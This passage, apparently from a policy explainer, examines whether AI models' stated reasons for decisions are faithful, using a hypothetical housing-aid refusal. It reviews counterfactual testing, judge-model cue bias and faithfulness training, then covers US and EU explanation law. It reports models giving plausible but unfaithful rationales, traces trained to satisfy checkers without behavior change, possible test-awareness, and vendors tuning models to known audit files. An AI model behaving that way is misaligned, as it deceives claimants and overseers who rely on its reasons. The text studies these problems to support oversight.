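An investigation cost about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigator, excluding the cost of running the model under study. Cheaper investigators succeeded at less than a tenth of that price. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effect of each edit, because many of the written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. An edit counts as changing the behavior if the behavior's rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged if the rate moves by 15 points or less.

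They also tested whether tools that read a model's internal computation could replace such experiments. A predictor model read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated whether the edit would change the behavior. It could also consult one of three tools that turn the numbers inside the model being studied into descriptions or labeled features. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two main models studied. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior but seldom connected them. One tool's outputs explicitly described the feature as causing the behavior for only 0.6 percent of the edits that had an effect.

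The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier experiments, where researchers had trained a model to hide something. A planted secret tends to show up as a concept that is out of place. But the cause of an ordinary decision is already in the file, so detecting that the model has registered the postcode doesn't show whether the postcode affected the decision. An official who can edit the postcode and rerun the file can test that directly. The tools' limitation matters more where no clean edit exists, such as when an overseer wants to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test.

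Guessing the cause may be easier than confirming it. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models only descriptions of four odd behaviors, whose causes other researchers had found with one of these tools. The models named the cause within their first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. An official could ask a capable model to list possible causes and then test each one.

### Changing only what should not matter

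New payslips change the evidence, so a different decision may be right. A postcode inside the district is not evidence under the agency's rule, and any effect it has is a fault. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, built a causal framework on this distinction for judge models. *X* stands for the evidence and *C* for cues that carry none, such as a label on a text. A judge is cue-invariant if changing *C* while holding *X* fixed alters neither its ranking *r* nor, on average, any measured property *φ* of its explanation *e*:

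$$\Pr(r \mid X, C) = \Pr(r \mid X), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X, C] = \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X]$$

Separating the two conditions is useful because a cue can leave the verdict alone and still change the reasons given for it.

In most of the experiments, five small judge models compared two summaries of the same document. One language model had written both summaries to mean the same thing, so neither deserved to win. The judges saw no labels, labels naming the kind of system behind each summary, the same labels reversed, or a credible-looking badge that meant nothing. In a fifth condition, they gave a verdict with one set of labels and were then told that the labels had been swapped. With an ordinary prompt, the judges changed 76 to 85 percent of their verdicts after this correction, even though the summaries stayed the same.

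Telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency barely reduced these reversals and made the judges more susceptible to padding. When the researchers added redundant text to one summary, 90 to 97 percent of the resulting shift in verdicts favored the padded summary, compared with 35 to 70 percent under the ordinary prompt. The shifts were modest, at most 14 percentage points. A list of criteria may give a judge more ways to express a preference it already has.

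A stricter procedure reduced reversals after the correction to between 5 and 22 percent. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion, citing the passages that supported them. The researchers then locked the notes, and the judge had to score and rank the summaries using only those notes. A housing agency could likewise make its model record separate findings on income and residence, citing the lines it relied on for each, before it writes any decision.

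Tapwal and colleagues describe cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. For example, a model that refused every claimant with the same letter would be perfectly cue-invariant. Their study reports no confidence intervals, so its broad pattern deserves more weight than its exact figures.

### How much credit has an explanation earned?

After running some of these tests, an agency still has to decide what it may say about its model. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) offers a graded standard. The paper covers language models that explain people's decisions, such as choices between gambles, but the grades carry over to a model's account of its own decisions.

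The lowest grade is prediction, which requires an account to predict the decisions correctly. "It refuses people with irregular payslips" might predict most of the agency's refusals without identifying their cause. The next is rationale generation, which requires only that the account be coherent and plausible. The highest is decision explanation, which requires evidence linking the account to whatever produced or shaped the decision. Wang argues that researchers often present evidence for the first two as if it established the third.

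To earn the top grade, a claim must specify what it explains, and the evidence must suit that target and rule out weaker accounts that would look equally good. The conclusion must also stay within what the researchers tested.

Agencies are most likely to skip the step of ruling out weaker accounts. To do this, the official can give a second model the file and the word "refused", and ask it to write the letter. If its letter is as convincing as the original, the quality of the original is no evidence that the decision rested on the stated ground. The official can also tell the second model that the claim was granted. If it then writes an equally good letter citing the same payslips in support of the claim, a letter's plausibility is very weak evidence of the reason for a decision. The counterfactual test avoids this problem because it checks whether the decision changes when the payslips change,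 which a writer who only justifies a known outcome cannot control.

In the example above, the agency could fairly claim that income and postcode together explain why this version of the model refused this file. The claim that the model decides on income would go well beyond the evidence.

### Training models to give accurate explanations

Developers can use the same kind of test as a training signal. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model for traces that let a second model predict what it would answer if the input changed. Suppose a prompt includes a professor's opinion and the model's answer depends on it. A good trace reveals this, so the second model can predict a different answer without the opinion. If the opinion made no difference, a good trace doesn't present it as a reason for the answer.

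Training raised readers' scores on planted cues by 35 points, on a measure that rewards catching real influence and penalizes false alarms. Accuracy rose by only 2 points on more general changes, such as reversing a question or asking it about something else. The gains from training on cues that argued for an answer also did not extend to cues that argued against one. A model trained this way might admit that a caseworker's note recommending refusal had swayed it, but not mention the influence of a note casting doubt on a lease. The training also leaves the influence in place, because it rewards the model for disclosing a cue rather than for ignoring it.

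Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained in both directions. A model described how it handles a type of request, such as requests for hate speech, and separately responded to an actual request of that type. A consistency score measured how well the description fit the response. The training objective combines two losses, with a weight *λ* between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{behavior}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$$

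With *λ* at 0, only the descriptions change to fit the behavior. This raised another model's success at predicting refusals from 36 to 92 percent. With *λ* at 1, the behavior changes to fit the descriptions, which cut failures on a standard set of harmful requests from 15 to 0.5 percent without making the model much more likely to refuse harmless ones.

For the housing agency, training the explanations to match the behavior could produce an honest letter that cites the postcode, a reason the agency's rule doesn't allow. Training the behavior to match the explanations would make the model apply the income limit at every address, which is closer to keeping a commitment in Schauer's sense. The choice is only as good as the consistency score, though, and in the experiment on refusals the same language model supplied the scores, playing jurors with different ethical views. Pres, Li and colleagues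 (2026), in *Position*, favor such training in general but cite evidence that it can amplify sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

Karvonen and colleagues found broader gains from training on CHIVE's varied experiments. They trained models to predict, yes or no, whether a given edit would change their own behavior, and the skill carried over to new investigations, a different source of conversations and planted cues. Training models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak readers predict behavior but misled strong readers with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

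The trained models also had no apparent advantage in predicting their own behavior. A model trained on data about a second model predicted the second model's behavior as well as the second model did. A model's account of its own reasons may therefore be about as reliable as a well-informed outsider's, and an official who can rerun the file has better evidence than either account.

### Unrealistic edits, cost and updates

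A counterfactual test depends on careful edits. If the official lowers the payslips but leaves bank statements that show larger deposits, the model may refuse because the documents conflict. If the official changes the postcode but the file still names a local school, the model may infer the old neighborhood, and the postcode will seem to have no effect. Karvonen and colleagues discarded about a tenth of their test items because a second attempt at the same edit didn't reproduce the result, and about another tenth because an edit had changed more than one thing. They also kept only behaviors with a fairly concrete cause, so real files may be messier than theirs.

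An overseer who tries a dozen substitute postcodes instead of one can better tell whether the original counted against the claimant or a substitute counted in the claimant's favor. If only the original leads to refusals, the model probably treats that postcode unusually.

The staff time needed to write believable variants of a real file and check them for conflicts costs much more than the computing, so an agency can't do this for every refusal. It can concentrate on borderline files, where a hidden influence can most easily change the decision, and add some files chosen at random so that it doesn't find only the problems it expects.

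Each result also applies only to the version of the model and instructions that was tested. After an update, the postcode effect could vanish, or a new one could appear, without any change in the letters. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that when a model has been trained on explanations of its original behavior and that behavior changes, its explanations tend to change to match. This is encouraging, but an agency would still need new experiments to know whether its own model's explanations had kept up. The practical course is to keep a fixed set of altered files, along with the results of earlier runs, and test the files again whenever the model or the instructions change.

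## What does the law now require when AI takes part in a decision?

An agency that kept such a set of altered files would know more about its model's reasons than a US court usually asks to know about an official's. The Administrative Procedure Act does not mention AI, so lawyers have had to work out how its duty of reasoned decision-making applies to AI. Several did so in a 2026 symposium on *Notice & Comment*, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. The question is a practical one. According to Dooling and Ascher's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and the Administrative Procedure Act*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has said it will use AI to help review public comments, and the Department of Veterans Affairs implied in a final rule that it had used AI but declined to say how.

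Lenders have more specific duties to explain automated decisions, as do organizations that handle personal data in the European Union. These duties differ in whether the explanation must accurately describe what happened inside the system.

### Can an agency rely on a chatbot's recommendation?

In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, Coglianese asked ChatGPT whether the EPA should tighten its national air standard for ozone, which is 70 parts per billion. ChatGPT confidently recommended 60 and gave plausible reasons. Coglianese concludes that the EPA could not lawfully adopt that figure by citing ChatGPT's answer alone. Officials would need a record showing that they had reviewed the health evidence, compared alternatives (including the current standard) and explained their choice.

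Coglianese does not object to AI as such. For a repeatable task, an agency can compare a tool's results with real outcomes or with human decisions. If the tool does better than people, that can justify using it, and refusing to use it would almost certainly be arbitrary. The EPA cannot validate an ozone recommendation this way, because it sets basically one national standard per pollutant and so has no series of past answers to check.

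Housing aid is a repeatable task because the agency applies the same two conditions to every claim. The agency can also check a sample of the model's decisions against careful human ones. On Coglianese's argument, good results could largely justify the choice of model. But they would not be a reason to refuse a particular claimant, whose file may be one the model gets wrong.

In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency should explain how it chose and prompted its model, how it checked the outputs, and why it considers the results reliable. They base this on older cases in which agencies had to explain the assumptions behind their mathematical models and defend any part that someone challenged. They also argue that people at the agency must deliberate. They mainly criticize a plan from DOGE, the government's cost-cutting unit,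 which allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated proposal to repeal regulations, and a hundredth of a second for each public comment.

They warn that if an agency approved a model's work on those terms, a court could find its reason "contrived", the word the Supreme Court used in the census case. The comparison is loose, because Ross's staff looked for a rationale after he had made up his mind, whereas a hurried official may have no view at all. Stack has a better objection to rubber-stamping, which is that Congress authorized the agency to act on its own judgment and the agency never exercised any.

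How closely a court should look may depend on the task. In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Orbea and Froude propose more scrutiny when Congress gave the agency broad discretion, when AI does substantive work rather than retrieving documents, and when the subject affects people's rights or safety. For housing aid, the first factor favors less scrutiny because the income limit leaves little room for value judgments. The other two favor more, because the model decides the substance of the claim and the claimant could lose a home.

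### Does *Chenery* require an account of the model's process?

Ping's *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results* sets the most demanding standard in the symposium, with three requirements for a government model. The model's decisions must fit the evidence, and its reasoning must use that evidence accurately. It must explain its decisions in enough detail that another model or a person could, at least in theory, replicate the result. The explanation must faithfully describe the process the model followed.

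The requirement about evidence restates what courts already require of agencies. Replication is newer, and it would catch some real faults, such as a total that nobody can reproduce from the payslips, but not a hidden cause. If the letter cites irregular payslips as evidence of earnings over the limit, a second official might well interpret them the same way and refuse, even though the postcode decided the model's output. Replication is also a stricter test than courts normally apply, since they uphold reasonable judgments that another official might have made differently.

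Ping bases fidelity on the 1943 *Chenery* decision, reasoning that because agencies generally cannot defend a decision with after-the-fact justifications, their models would "ideally" be able to describe the steps they took. Ping is right to say "ideally", because *Chenery* itself does not require this. Lawyers and computer scientists both object to post hoc justifications, but a court means those made after the agency's decision, while a researcher means those made after the model settles on an answer, which may be before it has written a word. If a model makes up a rationale after settling on a refusal, and the agency then prints that rationale in the refusal letter, it is post hoc for the researcher but not for the court.

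The *Chenery* rule can admit an unfaithful reason and exclude a faithful one, as two versions of the housing case show. In the first, the letter cites income and the payslips can support that finding, but the postcode made the difference. The agency can still defend the income ground because it gave that ground when it acted. In the second, the letter cites only the missing proof of residence. When the claimant sues, the agency runs careful counterfactual tests and finds that income caused the refusal. This explanation is faithful, but a court would disregard it because the agency did not give it at the time.

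*Chenery* requires a ground that the agency adopted when it acted. In that case, the Supreme Court did not ask how the SEC's commissioners had come to believe their grounds. An official who reads the payslips and agrees that they show too much income has supplied such a ground, whatever produced the model's output. If nobody read them, the claimant can at least argue that the agency never adopted the ground.

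The pretext cases give fidelity firmer support, but only when evidence of a false reason comes to light. If the agency's own tests had revealed the postcode effect and it still cited only income, its files would contain the kind of evidence that discredited Ross's explanation. An agency that never ran the tests would have no such evidence in its files, which unfortunately gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against testing.

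In *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, Jones and Ünel think most courts would probably not examine how an agency used AI if the agency bases its rule on evidence, responds to significant comments and explains the rule coherently, except perhaps when something outside the rule suggests that the agency relied too heavily on AI. They add that a judge who already distrusts the agency's reasons might be swayed by learning that AI helped to write them. They also think an agency is safer if officials choose among three options from the model, each with its advantages and drawbacks, than if they simply adopt the model's single proposal. That advice suits rulemaking better than benefits claims, where the agency has only two possible decisions and the rule is supposed to settle which is right.

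*A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between*, the closing post of Notice & Comment's symposium, reports no consensus on whether using AI is itself a legal issue. Bridget Dooling, one of the symposium's two editors, has argued that AI-drafted justifications for regulations cannot be lawful. Adam Crews, another contributor, warned that today's judges may ask where the statute contains any such limit. The editors list as an open question whether an agency must explain how its staff reasoned or whether "facially plausible justifications" are enough. Ping's fidelity requirement is therefore a proposal about what the law should or might become.

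### Hidden reasons and a visible mistake

Arvind Salem's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, compares a model's hidden reasons to pretext, since in both cases the stated reason may differ from the actual one. The comparison fits the harm to the claimant, who ends up contesting the wrong reason, but it is less useful for obtaining a remedy. The pretext rule normally requires signs of bad faith, and an official who passes on a model's rationale may sincerely believe it.

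Courts tolerate hidden human motives and police procedure instead. Salem doubts that they should extend this compromise to AI, because agencies need people but can do without a model. An oath, whistleblower protection and freedom-of-information laws also encourage staff to be candid, and none of these applies to software. Salem goes too far in claiming that an agency cannot know exactly what a model considered, unless the claim rests entirely on the word "exactly". A counterfactual test can show whether a postcode, for example, affected the decision. But someone has to think of testing it, and Salem points out that vendors' licences often stop agencies from seeing the training data and design of the systems they buy.

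Salem opens with a different kind of failure. In 2016, Arkansas hired a software company to build an algorithm that would assess how much care disabled patients needed. The algorithm reduced one amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems".

The reason was literally true, and by Salem's account it was also the actual basis for the decision. A fixed scoring formula would presumably treat all similar amputees the same way. Rerunning the case or checking whether the explanation was faithful would not have exposed the fault, because the system consistently and openly applied a bad measure of need. US courts call this kind of error failing to consider an important aspect of the problem, and they can find it without inspecting the software.

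### Specific reasons for refusing credit

US lenders have had a more direct duty since the 1970s under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender cannot just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The regulation's official commentary says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered and include every principal one.

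This is a faithfulness requirement, though it covers only the main factors. If the housing agency were a bank and the postcode were one of its model's principal reasons, a letter that cited only income would violate this rule, though not *Chenery*, even if the income finding was correct.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has recently loosened other rules. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes in force since July 21, 2026. They narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, added limits on special-purpose credit programs and removed the "effects test" (also called disparate impact), which had let people challenge a neutral policy because it fell more heavily on a protected group. Cooley lists no change to the duty to give reasons. The CFPB also withdrew a number of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty does not depend on guidance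 because it comes from the statute and the regulation.

A lender must still tell an applicant when their postcode was a principal reason for a refusal, but Regulation B is now harder to use against the unequal outcomes that relying on postcodes produces.

### A phone contract in Vienna

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's top court, the CJEU, explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet found CK's finances inadequate.

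When CK asked for an explanation, the firm replied that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and sent a score showing very good credit standing. The Austrian court hearing the case saw clear indications that this information was false, since the assessment actually used had led to a refusal. It asked the CJEU whether CK had a right to enough information to check the firm's explanation.

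The CJEU ruled that the firm had to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data to reach the result. If the firm had disclosed a different assessment from the one it used, it had to explain the difference. A plausible account of how such scores generally work would not be enough, nor would an accurate account of a different calculation.

The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. The CJEU said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. So an agency could not comply by handing over a long reasoning trace, even if every sentence were faithful. The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court might find it enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is the information a counterfactual test produces. The housing claimant would then learn that the same payslips would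 have led to a grant a few streets away.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted much more, including the formula, the value the firm gave CK on each factor, and scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could verify the explanation. CK could have compared those scores to check whether similar cases got similar results. The CJEU did not give CK a general right to such detailed information. It held that when a company says the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, the company must show it to the data-protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The authority or court may therefore be able to verify an explanation that the person can only partly check.

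The right mainly covers decisions based solely on automated processing. A company cannot avoid the rule just by splitting the work with another company. In a 2023 judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. But a decision could fall outside the rule if a housing official really weighs the file and uses the model's recommendation as one input. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reported in August that the European Parliament was still considering a draft regulation that would amend the GDPR.

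### Does Article 86 apply yet?

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with AI, even when a human takes part. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions that an organization takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and it must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so it mostly covers decisions that the GDPR does not.

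High-risk systems include those used to decide access to essential services, such as public benefits. The housing model would still be high-risk if an official signed the decision, because under draft guidelines that Kowalski describes, human involvement does not affect the classification.

Article 86 does not contain the CJEU's phrase "actually applied", so it is not yet clear whether an agency may say only that the model "assessed eligibility" and that income was the main element, leaving out the postcode. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organization that campaigned for the right, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. If courts accept that, an explanation should fail when what it omits sends the claimant after the wrong evidence.

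It is doubtful that anyone can use the right today. The AI Act began to apply generally on August 2, 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that amendments passed that summer kept this date except for provisions with their own dates, and Article 86 has no separate date. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendments, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the main duties attached to them. For benefits systems and the other uses on the same list, those rules start on December 2, 2027.

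A claimant could argue that legislators postponed the high-risk duties but left Article 86 alone. The agency could reply, first, that no operative rule yet makes its system high-risk. Second, the amended Act exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date, which includes any system in use now, unless the design later changes significantly. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply in any event, but not until August 2, 2030. The second reply is hard to answer from the text, so a claimant in 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

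### What each rule asks for

US federal agencies also follow instructions from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026), the office's 2024 memorandum on AI that affects people's rights required public consultation, notice, monitoring, human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions. In April 2025 the office replaced it with M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI and keeps duties to test systems before use, monitor them and offer a way to appeal. Orbea and Froude note that both administrations saw a need for more documentation, transparency and public input where the risks are greatest. These duties concern how agencies manage a system. Testing may well uncover a hidden cause of a refusal, but the duty to test does not require the agency to explain the refusal faithfully.

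| Rule | Consistent outcomes | Stated reasons | Faithful reasons | Stable reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative Procedure Act | Yes, unless the agency explains a relevant difference | Yes, given when it acts | Only on strong evidence of pretext | In part: the agency must explain a change of standard |
| US credit rules | Only as a ban on discrimination | Yes, and specific | Yes, for the principal reasons | No |
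| GDPR, as the CJEU reads it | No | Yes | Yes, for the procedure "actually applied" | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | Yes, the main elements | Unclear | No |
| US guidance on high-impact AI | Not directly, though testing may reveal problems | Not as a general duty | No | No |

The rules that most clearly require faithful reasons apply to one decision at a time. In the example of the file refused in all ten runs, the findings were contradictory, with five refusals based on income and five on residence. The agency's letter accurately reports the first run. A bank in the same position could satisfy the duty to give specific reasons, and a European agency could probably satisfy the duty to explain the logic, without mentioning that other runs contradicted the letter.

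The Administrative Procedure Act comes closer to requiring stability because courts applying it compare an agency's decisions across cases. In *American Whitewater*, the agency lost because it had not explained why it applied a stricter standard than before. A claimant whose income the model measured by the latest payslip could make the same complaint if the agency used a three-month average for others. The Act is harder to apply to repeated runs of one file, since no human agency ever decided the same claim ten times in quick succession. But if the agency kept the ten results, they would be part of the evidence before it, and it would have to explain why it accepted the five in which the income was too high.

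European claimants might also be able to use their right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. The CJEU treats the right to an explanation as a means of using other rights, including this one. If one finding puts a person's income over a limit and another puts the same income within it, they cannot both be accurate. A claimant who obtained both findings could ask the agency to correct the wrong one, without having to prove what caused the refusal.

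## Should overseers demand stable reasons as well as stable outcomes?

Existing law seldom requires a model's reasons to be compatible each time it decides the same file, so an overseer who wants stable reasons must ask for them. The four main approaches are to audit results across many cases, test the reasons in each case, require officials to form their own reasons, or have the agency's software derive the explanation directly from the eligibility rule.

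### Audit the results

Suppose the housing-aid agency receives 100,000 claims a year, 60,000 of them from people entitled to aid. Its caseworkers write careful letters but wrongly refuse 5 percent of those people. A model wrongly refuses only 2 percent, though its letters are less trustworthy. Switching to the model would get aid to 1,800 more households a year. A supporter of outcome audits would object to denying those households aid so that others can have better letters.

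Caputo describes mass adjudication as a statistical system in which an agency can estimate rates of error and bias from samples and appeals. Reversing one caseworker's decision may not change how that caseworker decides the next file, whereas correcting a shared model affects every later claim. Auditors can do much of the checking for error and bias without understanding the model, by rerunning files, comparing refusal rates between districts and asking experienced officials to decide a random sample again.

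A refused claimant can't tell from good statistics whether they are among the 2 percent. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) points out that a system may classify benefit claims correctly while the people affected have no meaningful way to challenge the rule, so explanation and review would still matter if AI became more reliable. The letters also affect the statistics. A claimant whose letter cites the wrong ground may give up, or appeal on the wrong point and lose, and the agency will then count the refusal as correct.

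The agency could respond by offering every refused claimant a fresh decision from an official who has not seen the first one, so nobody would have to rebut the model's reason. That would work well for people who appeal, but claimants would still have only the letter to help them decide whether to appeal and which documents to bring.

### Where do Caputo's proposals belong?

The centerpiece of Caputo's detailed plan for auditing government AI is a "Model and System Dossier", which an agency would add to the record that courts review. The agency would use it to document what the system does, whether it decides or only advises, where its data came from and how well it performs for different groups. The agency would also report its attempts to make the system fail, keep a log of changes, name the responsible officials and explain what the vendor refuses to disclose. A system that recommends refusing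 disability benefits would need much fuller documentation than one that sorts mail.

If an agency met a defined audit standard, with independent verification, courts would presume that the technical parts of its decision were reasonable. Caputo calls this "deference to audit". A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the agency's tests had missed, but not by arguing that AI is untrustworthy in general.

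This approach is mostly a form of outcome auditing, because a court would ask whether the agency had tested its system properly, not whether each explanation was faithful. But the Dossier also covers reasoning, since the agency would have to record which explanations the system can produce, such as written rationales or citations to evidence, and their known limitations.

Caputo's rule for updates goes further. An agency would have to update the Dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects whenever a model change was "material". One sign of a material change is a shift in the factors that drive the output. In Caputo's example, retraining shifts a disability model from relying heavily on work history to relying on medical evidence. Approval rates might stay the same, but claimants would need to present their cases differently. If an update in effect changed the legal standard, the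 agency would have to follow the usual procedure for amending a rule.

Caputo therefore wants the whole system's reasoning to be stable over time, or at least for the agency to announce when it changes. In the housing case, an update that replaced the three-month average with the latest payslip would count as a material change even if the refusal rate stayed the same. A preference for certain postcodes that was present from the start would not count as a material change, because nothing had changed. The agency's stress tests might reveal that preference, but only if someone thought to vary the address.

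Documentation can also become an end in itself. Caputo concedes that more procedure is an odd remedy in an article that partly blames procedure for ineffective government, but replies that an agency can reuse an audit across many decisions, so the cost of oversight should grow more slowly than the complexity of the system. Caputo accepts that the proposal fails if audit costs rise in proportion to complexity.

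Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that in Dutch municipalities the framework for government algorithms is often unknown or too complex, entries in the public register are incomplete, and purchased algorithms are a blind spot. A court that deferred to records like these would be assuming they were good when nobody had checked. Caputo's plan therefore depends heavily on its outside auditors, who might come from the Government Accountability Office, because an agency's internal auditors may miss the same problems as the staff they review.

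### Test the reasons in each case

Claimants also use a refusal letter as advice, so a reason that applies to most claimants but not to the recipient can harm that person. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that an explanation must contain enough information for people to verify it and object, not merely sound plausible.

People may also deserve reasons even when the decision is right. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, quotes a passage from Plato comparing two doctors. One just treats the patient, and the other first persuades the patient to cooperate. Both can heal, but a speaker in the dialogue calls the second way "by far the better". On this view, an agency that correctly refuses a claim but cannot honestly explain why has done only part of its job.

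To meet this standard, the agency could rerun every refused file, record a finding on each condition in every run, and test whether the outcome would change without the ground it plans to cite. It would send a file to an official if the findings contradicted each other or the cited ground made no difference. Ping's proposed fidelity requirement has a similar aim. The agency should require only that the reasons be compatible, because requiring identical reasons would flag letters that cite different grounds even when both grounds are valid.

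The main difficulty is staff time. If the agency refuses 40,000 claims a year and tests four versions of each file 30 times, it needs 4.8 million runs. It could probably afford the computing. But if staff spend half an hour preparing the altered documents for each file, the work takes 20,000 hours a year, which is enough time for officials to spend half an hour deciding each of those claims themselves.

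Defenders can reply that reruns need no staff time and that the agency can use altered files only in borderline cases. That is sensible, but claimants with clear files would then get reasons checked only by reruns, and the agency could no longer promise that every reason had been tested with altered files.

### Does demanding good reasons produce better excuses?

Caputo opposes making courts rely on agencies' explanations of AI-assisted decisions, partly because those explanations may not reflect what drove the output. A persuasive explanation would not show a court that the system worked properly. Incentives could make this worse, because if overseers send back letters that sound weak, agencies will buy models that write more persuasive ones. A model that can draw on thousands of past decisions can probably find support for either a refusal or a grant on the same irregular payslips. Training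 a model to produce reasoning traces that satisfy a checker can make the traces look better without changing how the model behaves.

The seriousness of the problem depends on what the overseer rewards. Scoring letters for clarity and persuasiveness directly rewards rationalization. Checking only for stability is hardly better, since using the same stock paragraph in every letter would pass. A counterfactual test is harder to pass with good writing alone.

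Caputo similarly recommends that agencies guard against invented rationales by checking citations against the record and comparing claims about what drove a decision with how the system behaves in similar cases. The objection is therefore strong against overseers who only ask for explanations, but much weaker against those who test them.

Some of the worry remains, because a vendor that knows which altered files the agency uses can tune its model to them. The agency therefore has to keep some of the files secret and replace them regularly. The agency may also prefer letters that discourage appeals, a risk Caputo mentions. Human officials can have the same preference, and their reasons are harder to test. An overseer who stopped asking for reasons would remove the incentive to invent them but would leave the claimant with nothing to contest.

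### Make officials form their own reasons

Another view is that the model's reasons don't matter because the institution has to supply its own. Cofone argues in *Public Institutions Can’t Outsource Their Reasoning* that courts and agencies must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions when they use AI, and that AI sometimes makes this harder.

Cofone's example is the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal. For most of the 2010s, the tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag possible fraud by parents who claimed help with daycare costs. The civil servants who reviewed the flagged claims received no information about why the system had assigned a high risk score. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the authority suspended the parents' benefits and asked them for more evidence, but consistently refused to say what was wrong or missing when they asked.

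Nationality was one of the factors. Cofone writes that families with dual nationality received higher scores, while Amnesty International says the model used a yes-or-no entry for Dutch citizenship. Either way, an official who saw only the score could not have known that nationality had raised it, so the official could neither defend nor reject the suspicion.

The number of victims is disputed. Cofone says the authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families. By January 2024, the finance ministry had recognized 33,335 people as victims (DutchNews.nl, 2024). But a newspaper investigation found that the ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims (reported in NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026).

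The algorithm was only part of the problem. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that between 2004 and 2019, parents had to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes because of tiny mistakes. The risk model was introduced only in 2013. Amnesty International adds that the authority had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for the operation, which gave it an incentive to accuse people whether or not they were guilty. A letter citing a missing signature could have accurately stated the reason for a demand that ruined a family. Officials might have questioned the rule if they had been required to defend the result as their own, though many apparently applied it for years without doing so.

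In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, an essay for an Australian public-law blog, Pasquale (2025) argues that some thinking is a duty officials cannot delegate. He relies on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a proposed development on land that First Nations women held sacred. A statute required the minister to consider the representations people had made, but the minister relied on a summary. Justice Burchett said that assistants could help the minister find the facts and arguments, but that the minister had to evaluate them personally. Justice Kiefel said that a minister who read only a summary would be considering "someone else's view" of the representations.

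If a colleague's summary was not enough, a model's recommendation with reasons attached looks worse, because the model does the weighing as well as the summarizing. The rule is hard to apply literally. Pasquale mentions a later case with more than 700 pages of submissions. He accepts that a minister need not read every page but thinks the minister should consider the core arguments. He finds that US law emphasizes explanation more than consideration, which may give agencies more room to let a model do both.

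There is also a reason to keep the model's explanations in the background. According to *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022), people may see AI that explains itself as more capable and intentional, and so blame it more. That can obscure the responsibility of the people who chose to use it. A claimant who receives a fluent letter from the housing model might argue with the software when they should be challenging the agency.

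The obvious weakness of this approach is that people rubber-stamp decisions. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) describes a broad consensus that human supervision is the key to sound automated decisions, but having human reviewers did not ensure sound decisions at the Dutch authority. Pasquale discusses the legal scholar Adam Samaha's doubts about "thoughtfulness audits", which would check whether officials had really considered a case. Rubber-stamping is hard to define and harder to verify, and even random audits cost money.

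An agency can still make rubber-stamping harder by having officials record their own findings on income and residence before they see the model's recommendation, so that disagreements become visible. Caputo suggests tracking how often officials reject the recommendation and whether they approve cases too quickly to have read them. An agency can use these figures to identify officials who do no checking, but not to confirm that the others thought well.

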